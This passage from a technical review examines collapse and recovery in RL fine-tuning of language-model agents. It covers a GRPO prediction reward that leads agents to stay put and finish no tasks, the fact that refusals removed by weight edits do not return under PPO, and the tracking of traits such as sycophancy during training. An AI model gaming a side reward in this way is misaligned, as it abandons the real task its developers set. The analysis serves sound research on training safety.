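By the end, the agents' predictions were 100% accurate, but their episodes ran to the 50-step limit and they finished no tasks. Wang replayed 12 episodes of the collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent. It visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy agent, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time. Only 0.5% of its moves were invalid, compared with 17.3% for the healthy agent, so it would have scored better on a formatting check.

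The study is named after an old puzzle about theories in which the brain tries to minimize surprise. If that is the goal, why don't animals sit in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens?

### How a reward of 0.01 comes to count as much as a reward of 1

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. The table shows the effect on three groups of four episodes.

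| Rewards | Advantages with the division | Advantages without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 |
| 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −0.015, −0.005, 0.005, 0.015 |
| 10, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 7.485, −2.505, −2.495, −2.485 |

When one of the four episodes succeeds, its reward of 10 accounts for most of the standard deviation, and the prediction rewards have little effect. When all four fail, the episodes differ mainly in their prediction rewards, and dividing by the much smaller standard deviation magnifies those differences. GRPO then trains the agent to be predictable as strongly as it would otherwise train it to succeed.

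Lowering the coefficient doesn't help. If $s_i$ is episode $i$'s prediction score before scaling, with mean $\bar{s}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$ over the group, then

$$\frac{\lambda s_i - \lambda \bar{s}}{\lambda \sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

and $\lambda$ drops out. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages in failed groups were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and all three runs ended with a success rate of 1% or less.

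Normalizing only four values cannot produce advantages that large. The training software was computing the mean and standard deviation over every step of all four episodes, up to 200 values, and a single outlier among 200 can reach an advantage of about 14. This also explains why the limit of 0.1 on the episode total gave no protection. If an agent's accuracy alternates between 0.5 and 1, its step rewards alternate between +0.05 and −0.05 and add up to nearly zero, but each step still gets an inflated advantage.

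The process reinforces itself because an agent that stays where it can predict everything finishes fewer tasks, so more groups contain no success. With four episodes per group, 18% of groups fail completely at a success rate of 35%, 66% at 10%, and 92% at 2%. In two runs where this share was recorded, it rose to 100% and stayed there. Group size made no consistent difference, as runs with groups of 4, 8 and 16 reached zero success at steps 85, 135 and 80, even though larger groups should fail completely less often.

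The agents also lost 0.1 for each invalid action, and the division inflates that penalty too. The experiment with different coefficients can't separate the two effects, but the ordinary GRPO runs can, because they had the same penalty and never collapsed.

### Taking the ingredients away

The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from runs that removed one ingredient at a time. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's results, first averaged over the last six training checks of 32 episodes each, and then in the 140-game test.

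| Training | End of training | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| With the prediction reward | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| With the prediction reward, no division | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| No prediction reward, no division | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| With the prediction reward, dropping failed groups | 39.6% | 40.7% |

Removing the division, a change to a single setting, raised success from about zero to 51.6%, slightly above the 49.5% baseline. A run without the prediction reward did equally well, so that reward contributed nothing to the recovery. Wang calls dropping the failed groups a partial rescue because that run finished 10 points below the baseline in training. In the final test the gap was only 2 points, and three ordinary GRPO runs with different random seeds differed by up to 8 points, so the shortfall may be noise.

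Results from other training methods also suggest that dividing by a group's standard deviation caused the collapse. GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that adds a second level of grouping but keeps this division, collapsed under the prediction reward. PPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++ did not. PPO doesn't use groups, RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other episodes without dividing, and REINFORCE++ divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. These were single runs, but the difference between GiGPO's zero and the 37–48% that the other three reached is too large to be noise.

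Inflated noise alone did not trap the agent. When Wang replaced the prediction score with random numbers of similar spread, success fell to 23.4% but never to zero. Getting trapped also requires a signal the agent can learn to control, and it can easily control predictions by staying put.

The failure also occurred on WebShop. With a small product catalog, the prediction reward lowered success from 60.4% to 1.0%, and removing the division restored it to 59.4%.

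*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares GRPO with two variants. Dr. GRPO omits the division by the group's standard deviation, and DAPO drops groups whose standard deviation is zero. Filtering out groups with zero spread in total reward would not have protected Wang's agents, because four failures with slightly different prediction scores have a small but nonzero spread. Wang's filter worked because it used task success.

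The same inflation can happen without any prediction reward. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained language models to recommend items and rewarded them by how many people had named each item. When only one list in a group contains an item that anyone named, that list gets the same advantage whether one person in 40 named the item or all 40 did. In one run with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. The paper calls this a worst case, since another model trained normally once the reward also controlled for length.

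*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers when a learned, noisy model supplied the reward. Removing it made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. The division therefore becomes harmful when the differences within a group are mostly noise or a side reward.

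### Three failed revivals

Knowing the cause did not help Wang revive an agent that had already collapsed.

The simplest attempt at recovery was to keep training. The 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained for 120 more steps after its success rate reached zero, with the prediction reward still on, and did not recover.

In another run, with the 4-billion-parameter model, Wang gradually lowered the coefficient from 0.1 to zero throughout training. The agent began to fail at about step 57, when the coefficient was still 0.068. The coefficient was below 0.01 for about the last 30 steps, and success stayed at zero. Wang treats those steps as practically ordinary GRPO. That isn't quite right by the study's own algebra, because the division cancels any coefficient above zero. A run with a coefficient of 0.01 collapsed too. But by the last 30 steps of this run, the agent's predictions were perfect,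 so there was little left to inflate.

In the third and most informative attempt, Wang took a 4-billion-parameter agent 70 steps after it first scored 0% on a check, switched off the division, and trained it for another 50 steps. Training with the division off from the start had prevented the collapse, but after this late switch the agent scored 0% on 11 checks in a row. The advantages shrank from between 5 and 9 to about 0.1, so the inflation had stopped. But because every episode failed and every prediction was correct, almost nothing distinguished one episode from another.

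In the collapsed runs, entropy recovered to 0.39, 0.44 and 0.52 for the three model sizes, the same order as in the models they started from. Wang attributes this to the KL penalty. An engineer watching only entropy would have wrongly thought that the agents were improving.

Wang concludes that the collapse is irreversible, but the evidence supports only the narrower claim that 50 to 120 steps of training on the agent's own failures don't reverse it. Each attempt was a single run, and none showed the agent a successful episode or went back to a checkpoint from before the collapse.

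When Wang removed the pressure early, lowering its coefficient faster so that it reached zero while the 4-billion-parameter agent was still improving, the agent never collapsed and ended at 40.1%.

### An agent that escaped by itself

One agent did recover from a success rate of zero, but it had a different training signal. In this part of the study, Wang dropped the prediction reward and instead trained the model to imitate the correct prediction by adding an ordinary next-token loss to GRPO with a weight of 0.1.

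In a model with 4 billion parameters, this caused no collapses, and average success in the final test over three seeds rose from 44.1% to 59.5%. The content of the predictions wasn't the reason for the improvement, since a model trained on predictions shuffled between steps reached 81.4% and one trained on random words reached 87.1%. Wang thinks the extra loss acts as a regularizer, restraining the policy in some useful way whatever the text is.

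With 8 billion parameters, the same recipe gave three very different runs. One fell to zero within 20 steps and failed 27 checks in a row, until training ended. Another led every other run at 71.9%, then dropped to zero at about step 85. The third also fell to zero, at steps 20 to 30, but recovered without intervention and scored 85.0% in the final test, 40 points above ordinary GRPO.

The agent that recovered may have kept succeeding occasionally. It failed all 96 episodes in three checks, but an agent that succeeds 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of doing that. With a 3% success rate, a training batch of 32 episodes would still include a success more often than not. The agent that stayed at zero failed 864 test episodes, and its training batches contained no successes either.

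Halving the weight of the extra loss let the first of these agents recover too, and it finished at 65.1%. This suggests that the weight affects whether an agent gets stuck, though six runs of the 8-billion-parameter model are too few to estimate how often that happens.

### The early-warning rule

Since late repairs failed, Wang looked for a signal that would come in time. The rule raises an alarm once a run has met three conditions:

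- entropy has declined
- prediction accuracy has reached 95%
- the average episode has reached 95% of the maximum length, or 47.5 steps out of 50

Wang set the thresholds on four collapsed runs and then applied the rule to 14 others. The rule flagged all three runs that collapsed, 73, 53 and 13 steps before success fell permanently to nearly zero. It also flagged one of the 11 runs that looked healthy, and that run's agent later scored 38.6% in the final test, a little below the baseline.

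Low entropy by itself would have been a poor warning sign of collapse. Entropy fell to 0.095 in the run saved by removing the division, while that agent was doing well. In a run with the imitation loss, it reached 0.04 just before success jumped from 28% to 59%.

The rule applies only to agents that make predictions, and it can't detect the 8-billion-parameter collapses under the imitation loss, where episodes didn't run to the limit. Several runs that collapsed later were never scored against it. The lead times also overstate how long there is to make repairs, because they count down to the point where success is almost gone, and repairs have to come before the decline begins. In the four runs used to set the rule, the warning signs came 15 to 30 steps before the decline.

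### Coding models that partly recovered

Other collapsed models have improved with ordinary GRPO. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to write programs. Instead of running tests on the programs, they rewarded the model for confidence, which they measured in four ways. Accuracy improved at first, but then the model learned to increase its confidence by giving shorter answers, and its responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer.

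The team then trained checkpoints from before and after this decline for 40 more steps each with GRPO, now rewarding programs that passed real tests. GRPO training that started from the original model reached 15.4%.

| Confidence measure | GRPO from step 50 | GRPO from step 105 | Entropy at step 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.1% | 12.0% | 0.14 |
| Token entropy | 15.1% | 14.8% | 0.13 |
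| Probability disparity | 14.6% | 14.2% | 0.13 |
| Trajectory entropy | 14.3% | 13.9%, then 12.9% | 0.08 |

Jin and colleagues conclude in their main text that GRPO can't recover the late checkpoints, but the results in their appendix are more encouraging. Two of the four checkpoints came within about a point of the original model's result, and both were still improving. A difference of that size is too small to mean much on 279 problems with four answers each. The model with the lowest entropy improved briefly and then got worse.

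Entropy doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the self-certainty model started with as much entropy as the two models that recovered and still did worst. But all of these models had kept some ability. After 200 steps of the self-certainty reward, the model still solved 9.3% of the problems. GRPO sampled a group of 16 answers per problem, so if the problems were equally hard, about four in five groups would contain at least one correct program.

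### Rolling back to a healthy checkpoint

The other way to recover is to abandon the collapsed policy and return to an earlier version. *Long-MDR* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a 9-billion-parameter agent that researches questions by searching for text and images, in episodes of up to 75 tool calls. Partway through training, entropy fell sharply, and reward and validation scores stopped improving.

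Their rule for detecting this compares moving averages of entropy $H$ and answer score $a$ over a window of $w$ updates:

$$\bar{H}_{u-w} - \bar{H}_u \ge \delta_H \quad\text{and}\quad |\bar{a}_u - \bar{a}_{u-w}| \le \delta_a$$

Both conditions have to hold for several checks in a row. Like Verma's stopping rule, this one doesn't treat a fall in entropy alone as a failure. The paper gives no values for the window or the thresholds, so other developers would have to find their own.

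When the run triggered the rule, the team went back to step 20 and restored the optimizer's state along with the model, which avoids an abrupt change in the size of the first updates. They also set the entropy bonus to 0.005 and lowered the learning rate from 0.000002 to 0.0000015. In the restarted run, entropy recovered, the KL divergence grew more slowly, and validation scores rose above those of the original run.

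This result is useful for anyone running such training, since collecting one batch of episodes took about 25 minutes. But it is one restart, and the team didn't test the changes separately. Restarting with the old settings might have worked too, because the agent would have sampled different episodes. The team reports only five steps of the continuation, too few to tell whether the entropy bonus would eventually cause a blow-up like the one in Verma's search agent. The last validation score, 42.3%, was also measured with a limit of 75 tool calls. With a limit of 50, the agent scored 35.7% in the paper's main comparison.

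Tang and colleagues had also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. A language model graded their agent's answers, and its grades varied slightly when it marked the same answer twice. A gap of 0.02 between two answers' grades should have little effect on training, but the division would give it the same effect as a gap of 0.5.

Rollbacks also work after numerical failures. In *AutoRL*, Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had AI agents supervise the training of a coding model for 14.7 days. The run failed 11 times, seven of them because a calculation produced an invalid number. Each time, training resumed from a saved checkpoint with its optimizer state. During the run, the agents cut the learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.000002, tightened the limits on probability ratios, and used 32-bit arithmetic for sums in the mixture-of-experts layers. The share of software problems solved on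 the first attempt rose from 52.3% to a peak of 65.1% and ended at 63.2%. Because these checkpoints held a working policy, the run shows that training can resume after a crash without losing much progress, but not that a damaged policy can recover.

### What seems to decide whether performance returns

These cases suggest that entropy is a poor guide to whether a policy can recover. Wang's agents regained their entropy but kept scoring zero, while two of the coding models recovered from an entropy of 0.13. Unlike Wang's agents, those coding models still had some successes to learn from. One of the overtrained coding checkpoints that Aphale and Liu could not rescue is an intermediate case. Only about 2% of its programs were correct, and its chance of solving a problem within ten tries had fallen from 52.7% to 17.6%, but that chance rose to 33.1% by the end of the same run.

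Successes aren't enough for recovery if the cause of the collapse remains. The coding models recovered after their developers replaced the faulty reward, and Wang's fast schedule worked because it removed the reward in time. A persisting cause may also explain why the Qwen team's large models failed again after restarts from earlier checkpoints, though the team didn't establish this.

A weak hint comes from an experiment on simulated robots. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) briefly raised the learning rate in the middle of training. PPO collapsed and never recovered, while two other methods, SAC and TD3, stayed stable. Those two keep learning from stored experience, so they can still learn from earlier successes after a bad update. PPO learns only from what its current policy has just done. This difference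 may explain the results, but the experiment didn't test it.

If a collapsed agent stays stuck because it lacks successes, showing it some should help. The tool-use experiments that alternated GRPO with training on correct solutions used a similar method, but to prevent collapse. Wang's collapsed agents would be a good test, because removing the division had already stopped the inflation and only the lack of successes remained to be fixed.

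A larger experiment could measure how far a policy can fall and still recover. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) used a suitable design, though not on language models. It took 23 good checkpoints of a PPO agent, damaged each by randomly reversing the sign of the advantages, and then resumed normal training. Damaging a language model in the same way for different lengths of time would produce policies with success rates from near normal down to zero, all with the same known and removable cause.

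## Whether a run that looks recovered has lasting behavioural damage

In some runs, the loss spikes or the reward dips, then the curves return to normal. But loss, reward and KL don't measure whether the model still refuses harmful requests, tells the truth, or stands by a correct answer when a user objects. After the instability, a model could be as good at mathematics as before but less reliable at refusing harmful requests.

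No published study appears to have used a proper comparison run to test whether preference or reinforcement fine-tuning leaves lasting behavioural damage after a run seems to recover. Nor do developers seem to have reported how the checkpoints they kept after a spike compare in behaviour with those from a run without one. The DPO chatbot run whose loss spiked and later fell almost to zero had no such comparison. The agents with recurring entropy eruptions are slightly more relevant, because invented product details could persist from one eruption to the next, but those runs kept erupting and so never fully recovered. The rest of the evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from training that never became unstable.

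### What a fair test needs

An experimenter would start two runs from one checkpoint and disturb only one of them, for instance by reversing the sign of the advantages for 20 updates. Both would then train normally on the same prompts for the same number of updates. Repeating this with different random seeds gives $n$ pairs, and the damage to a behavior $b$, such as the refusal rate, is the average difference

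$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(b_i^{\text{disturbed}} - b_i^{\text{undisturbed}}\big)$$

Ordinary fine-tuning also changes behavior, so the disturbed model must be compared with one trained the same way but without the disturbance. If we compared it with its starting checkpoint instead, we would attribute every change from training to the disturbance.

The two models should also end with about the same reward, or the disturbed one may just be less trained. Matching reward can conflict with matching the number of updates, since a disturbed run may fall behind and need extra updates to catch up. An experimenter who saves checkpoints during training can compare the models once at equal updates and once at equal reward. Damage that appears in both comparisons is unlikely to come from a difference in the amount of training.

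The experimenter must be able to switch the disturbance on and off. If one run spikes because its learning rate is ten times higher throughout, the higher learning rate might change the model's behavior even without the spike.

Small tests would miss a lot of damage. Suppose the undisturbed model refuses 90% of harmful requests and the disturbed one 85%. With 100 requests, the standard error of that gap is about 4.7 percentage points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 requests, it is about 1.5 points. More requests don't reduce the differences between seeds, though. If runs with identical settings vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, comparing five pairs of disturbed and undisturbed runs leaves a standard error of about 1.9 points from seed differences alone, however many requests each model answers.

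The tests should cover refusal, honesty and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). Refusal tests need harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would look undamaged.

### Two routes to the same β

Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, compared two ways of training Mistral-7B with DPO. One set of models trained for 200 steps at $\beta = 0.01$. The other trained for 200 steps at $\beta = 0.02$, then 200 more at 0.01. Both finished at the same $\beta$, so any difference between them had to come from their training history.

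Each test probe was a short question with a right and a wrong continuation. The score is the average log-probability per token of the right continuation minus that of the wrong one, so a positive score means the model favors the right one. The table gives scores averaged over five seeds.

| Probes | $\beta = 0.01$ only | 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (3 questions) | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
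| Output format (4) | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims (2) | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Pollanen concludes that training at a higher $\beta$ can cause losses that remain after $\beta$ is lowered. The test was fair in some respects, since the models shared a starting point and the comparison used several seeds. But the models trained at the higher $\beta$ first also had twice as many training steps, and the experiment had no control run of 400 steps at 0.01.

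Pollanen's sweep of $\beta$ values suggests that the extra steps matter. Runs stopped after 200 steps scored −0.02 on logic with $\beta = 0.02$ and +0.04 with $\beta = 0.01$. That gap of 0.06 is much smaller than the 0.41 between the two paths. Each score comes from a single run, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it gives little reason to attribute the larger gap to the higher $\beta$.

The probes are also few and noisy. The sweep's run at $\beta = 0.01$ scored +1.25 on resisting false claims, while five runs at the same setting averaged −0.75, a difference twice as large as the one between the paths. For logic, a second statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0625, the lowest that test can give with five pairs. When the models in the sweep solved school mathematics problems instead of rating continuations, accuracy was highest at $\beta = 0.02$, the setting that had appeared to harm reasoning.

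Even without these problems, the result would be only loosely relevant to recovery from instability. A $\beta$ of 0.02 is an ordinary setting, a fifth of the value Meta used for Llama 3, and neither path included a deliberate disturbance.

### Abilities that disappear in ordinary training

Extra training alone can remove abilities. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, measured this for steerability, a model's ability to take a particular perspective when a user asks for it. Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one that favors personal independence and one that favors the group. For each of six such contrasts, they trained one copy of a model toward each side and tested both copies throughout training.

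The models soon chose the trained side by default, as intended. As training continued, they also became worse at giving the other side's answer when explicitly told to. This happened with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF, and extended to topics that the training questions didn't cover.

Steerability fell with the number of steps. At a fixed number of steps, it also fell as the KL penalty became weaker, so training length is not the only cause. The optimal policy for the KL-penalized objective shows why the penalty matters. If the starting model finds two answers equally likely and their rewards differ by $\Delta r$, the odds of the better answer become

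$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = e^{\Delta r / c}$$

where $c$ is the coefficient of the penalty. With a reward gap of 0.1, a coefficient of 0.1 gives odds of 2.7 to 1, and a coefficient of 0.02 gives 148 to 1. A weak penalty can turn a slight preference into near certainty.

None of this training was designed to be unstable. The RLHF runs even avoided sampling, because there were only two possible answers and the team could calculate the expected reward exactly. If a model loses steerability after a spike and recovery, it might therefore have done so even without the spike.

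Dierking and colleagues also tested whether the models could still recognise a perspective, by showing them one and asking which of two answers expressed it. On most of the questions where steering failed, the models could no longer tell. Training only on these recognition questions restored much of the lost steerability and left the default behaviour mostly unchanged. An ability that has disappeared from a test may therefore be fairly easy to restore, so an experimenter who finds damage after a spike should check whether a little targeted training removes it.

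The results also depended on the test format. Some checkpoints that no longer picked the requested side's answer from two options could still argue for that side in their own words, although that ability declined later. Probes that only compare the probabilities of fixed answers, like Pollanen's, may therefore detect a loss before it affects what the model writes.

### A KL that returns to normal

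KL divergence seems to measure how far the policy is from a model known to work, but it is an unreliable sign of recovery because it can fall while the policy stays broken. In the last stage of the five-stage run in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, one huge update broke the policy. KL then fell back, but the policy never recovered.

In each stage, a 30-billion-parameter model wrote checklists for judging answers to research questions and was then trained with GRPO to satisfy them. The next stage started from the resulting model. The last column of the table shows the average score on three outside tests of research and search.

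| Stage | Final KL | Final entropy | Late gradient norm | Average reward | Rewards near 0 or 1 | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.094 | 1.20 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 5% | 51.3 |
| 3 | 0.086 | 1.28 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 20% | 51.1 |
| 4 | 0.066 | 1.17 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 25% | 22.7 |
| 5 | 0.055 | 1.27 | 0.004 | 0.19 | 77% | too degenerate to test |

In stage 4, KL, entropy and gradient norm looked like those of the healthy stages, and the reward was the highest so far. But the model was writing fluent answers that had little to do with the questions, and its score on one of the outside tests had dropped from 42.1 to 5.1. (A figure caption in the paper describes an exploding KL in a fourth-stage run, but the table for this model gives a maximum of only 0.082.) This was overoptimization of a faulty reward more than instability, but a developer still couldn't have used those curves to certify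 the model as sound.

The paper measures KL from the model at the end of the previous stage, so when the KL fell in stage 5, the policy was moving back toward the already badly damaged stage 4 model.

Two other measurements did reveal the crash. The average reward dropped to 0.19, and 77% of rewards were close to 0 or 1. The paper recommends stopping when that share rises above 15% and is more than double its value in the previous stage. This rule would have stopped the run at stage 3, before the outside scores fell, although the rule was checked only on runs that had already been examined.

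KL can also miss damage because it is an average. Suppose a model used to refuse harmful requests 99% of the time and now refuses them half the time. If each response is simply a choice between refusing and complying, the KL divergence on those requests is

$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.01} \approx 1.61$$

If harmful requests are 1% of the prompts and nothing else has changed, the KL averaged over all prompts is 0.016. A run that trains only on mathematics would have no harmful requests among its prompts, so its logged KL would be zero.

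### Speech models that collapse and repair themselves

The most detailed record of a model collapsing and recovering without intervention comes from supervised fine-tuning. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, trained three speech-recognition models to transcribe five Chinese dialects. The models learned from correct transcripts, with no reward and no sampling during training. Speech recognition is useful here because the share of wrong characters measures quality exactly.

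Each run had 391 updates. At a learning rate of 0.0001, all three models' error rates rose sharply within the first few updates, both on the dialects and on Mandarin, which wasn't in the training data. Qwen3-ASR and FireRed-LLM recovered quickly and ended up about as accurate on the dialects as they did with a rate ten times lower, but they stayed worse on Mandarin. MiMo-Audio never recovered. At a rate of 0.001, none of the models recovered, although the loss fell after a brief rise.

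Wang and colleagues investigated the collapse by building hybrid models, with some layers from the original model and the rest from a partly trained one. The two sets of layers worked together very badly around the peak of the collapse but were more compatible by the tenth update. In the runs that never recovered, no group of original layers could restore recognition. A recoverable collapse therefore looks like a temporary mismatch between layers, with most of the model's knowledge intact.

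The lasting loss of Mandarin looks like damage from the collapse, and an engineer with only these curves would probably have concluded that. Wang and colleagues tested this by steering a second copy of each of the two models around the collapse. If $\theta_s$ stands for this copy's weights at step $s$, each step was

$$\theta_{s+1} = \theta_s + a_s\,u_s^{\text{own}} + b_s\,u_s^{\text{first run}}$$

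where the two $u$ terms are the updates that the optimizer computed for the copy itself and for the original run. The copy kept its pretrained weights through the first ten steps, when the original run was collapsing. It then mostly followed scaled updates from the original run and gradually switched to its own, and after step 70 it trained normally.

The copies avoided the sharp rise in errors, but their Mandarin later deteriorated toward the level of the models that had collapsed. Continued training on dialects can therefore cause the lasting loss even without an early collapse.

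This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing a disturbed run with an undisturbed one that had the same data and learning rate, but the copies weren't independent. They used updates from a run that had already collapsed, and those updates may have carried over some of its Mandarin loss. A similar end point also doesn't rule out a small effect of the collapse, which would take several pairs of runs to detect.

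The experiment also suggests that a flat error curve may hide forgetting. In the runs that collapsed, the Mandarin error levelled off after the recovery. Wang and colleagues think the model was still repairing the early damage while slowly forgetting Mandarin, and that the two effects offset each other. The copies had less damage to repair, so their forgetting was easier to see.

Recognition could also return before training had settled. At each step, the team computed a separate gradient for each dialect and measured how evenly their energy was spread over five directions:

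$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k^2}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of energy in direction $k$. The result is 5 if the shares are equal and about 1.5 if one direction has 80% and the others 5% each. In successful runs it rose to nearly 5 and stayed there, while in failed runs it stayed low or kept fluctuating. Accuracy sometimes recovered before this number stabilized, so a model may produce good output after a collapse somewhat before the optimizer is stable again.

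### Spikes that precede a lower loss

A loss spike at the start of fine-tuning can accompany a better final result. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained models with 150 million parameters on general web text and then on a small amount of mathematics, code or instructions. The loss jumped in the first few steps of the second stage. Higher learning rates produced a larger jump but a lower final loss.

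This is a good reason not to lower the learning rate merely to remove a spike. It doesn't show that the spike was harmless, because the learning rate also differed, and the benefit of the higher rate may have outweighed any harm from the spike.

Kotha and Liang leave that question open and suggest how the spike could do harm. When they mixed some web text into the second stage, the models learned as much from the small datasets as they would otherwise have learned from up to 1.87 times as much data. One possible reason is that the mixture makes the change of data less abrupt, so the model wastes fewer steps recovering from the spike. Another is that the web text prevents overfitting, which is unrelated to the spike. These experiments, too, used ordinary next-token training, and Kotha and Liang judged the small models by their loss on the new data, so the results provide no evidence about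 refusal or honesty.

### Damage that further training leaves alone

The best evidence on whether later training repairs a known change in behavior comes from models that researchers altered on purpose. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026), the researchers removed most of the ability to refuse from five chat models by editing their weights. They first found the direction $d$ in which a model's internal activity differs between requests that it refuses and requests that it answers. For the Llama models, they then removed that direction from every matrix $W$ that writes to the model's running internal state:

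$$W' = W - d\,d^{\top}W$$

The other two models got a weaker version of the same edit. Each edited model then received one of two kinds of ordinary training. One was 1,024 steps of supervised fine-tuning on general instructions, about 0.1% of which had refusals as answers. The other was about 420 steps of PPO with a reward model that gave harmful answers low scores. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests the models refused.

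| Model | Original | After the edit | After supervised training | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |

Supervised training restored much of the refusal behaviour, while PPO restored almost none. Glass and colleagues warn against treating this as a comparison of the two methods, because the data and settings differed. They attribute the contrast to how strongly each kind of training counteracted the edit. The supervised data contained refusals that the model could imitate. In the PPO runs, a model that almost never refuses would rarely produce a refusal for the reward model to score highly. The same problem kept Yu Wang's collapsed agents at zero.

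Behavior and weights gave different answers about recovery. The researchers measured how much of the edit training had undone with

$$\rho = \frac{\|d^{\top}W_{\text{after}}\| - \|d^{\top}W_{\text{edited}}\|}{\|d^{\top}W_{\text{original}}\| - \|d^{\top}W_{\text{edited}}\|}$$

which is 0 if the edit is fully intact and 1 if the original strength has returned. The average was 0.004, even though refusals had come back in the supervised runs. The models had evidently found another way to refuse. A developer can't infer from repaired behavior that the weights are back to normal, or from altered weights that the behavior is still damaged.

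A second edit, which made models write shorter answers, was compared with models that lacked the edit but had the same PPO training. After that training, the edited models averaged 59 tokens when asked for a brief answer, compared with 96 for the others. The difference clearly lasted, and this comparison meets more of the conditions for a fair test than any other reinforcement learning evidence here. But the edit precisely targeted one behavior, whereas a gradient explosion changes many things at once. Answer length is also very different from honesty or sycophancy.

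The results still suggest that later training is likely to repair a behavior damaged by a spike if that training exercises the behavior. After a spike in a run on mathematics problems, for example, later updates would quickly restore the ability to solve such problems and the reward would recover, but nothing in the data would restore lost refusals. Training that exercises a behavior can also weaken it, as when DPO on refusals made Llama-3 refuse less.

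### Measuring a trait during the run

Testing a model only before and after training can't show when a behavior changed. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 3, 2026) addresses this with Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait, such as a form of misalignment, more or less common during reinforcement learning. Researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research tested the framework on several training pipelines.

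*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a related method based on the Price equation, which biologists use to explain how a trait spreads through a population. Let $s_t$ be a score for how strongly an answer shows the trait, and let $T_t$ be its average over the policy's answers at checkpoint $t$. If $w = \pi_{t+1}/\pi_t$ is the factor by which an answer's probability changes, then

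$$T_{t+1} - T_t = \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(w, s_t)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{t+1}}[s_{t+1} - s_t]}_{\text{transmission}}$$

The selection term is positive if answers with the trait became more likely. The transmission term measures changes in the score of the same answer, which can happen if the score comes from the model's own internal activity. The transmission term is zero if a fixed judge scores the text.

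Suppose 10% of answers are sycophantic and training makes those answers 1.2 times as likely. The selection term is then 0.12 − 0.10, or 2 percentage points. Detecting a change that small takes many samples, because even with 1,000 answers from each checkpoint, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points.

Such a method could help separate the effect of a spike from the effect of the reward. For a small, well-behaved update, $w$ is roughly $1 + \eta A$, where $A$ is the advantage and $\eta$ the size of the step, so the reward alone should change the trait by about $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, s)$. If sycophantic answers have an advantage 0.5 higher than other answers and $\eta$ is 0.1, the expected rise is 0.45 points per update. A jump of 8 points during a spike would be far more than the reward could explain. If the covariance were close to zero in the updates after the spike, training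 would no longer be raising or lowering the trait, so the jump would probably remain.

The approximation fails when an update is very large, as in a gradient explosion. The ratios $w$ also become extreme, so a few answers can dominate the estimate. Around a spike, it would be safer to sample fresh answers from both checkpoints and measure the trait directly, as *Trait Hitchhiking* also does.

Even with these measurements, a developer still needs an undisturbed run for comparison, because some traits change steadily without any spike. One example is language drift, a gradual shift in a model's command or use of a language during fine-tuning. At the lowest learning rate, Qwen3-ASR had only a mild early rise in errors, yet its Mandarin slowly got worse as it learned the dialects. FireRed-LLM's Mandarin hardly changed at the same learning rate, so a developer can't subtract a standard amount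 of drift. Suppose a reasoning model mixes two languages in 1% of its answers before training and in 6% after a run that spiked and recovered. If an otherwise identical run without the spike ends at 5%, the spike accounts for only one of the five percentage points of increase.
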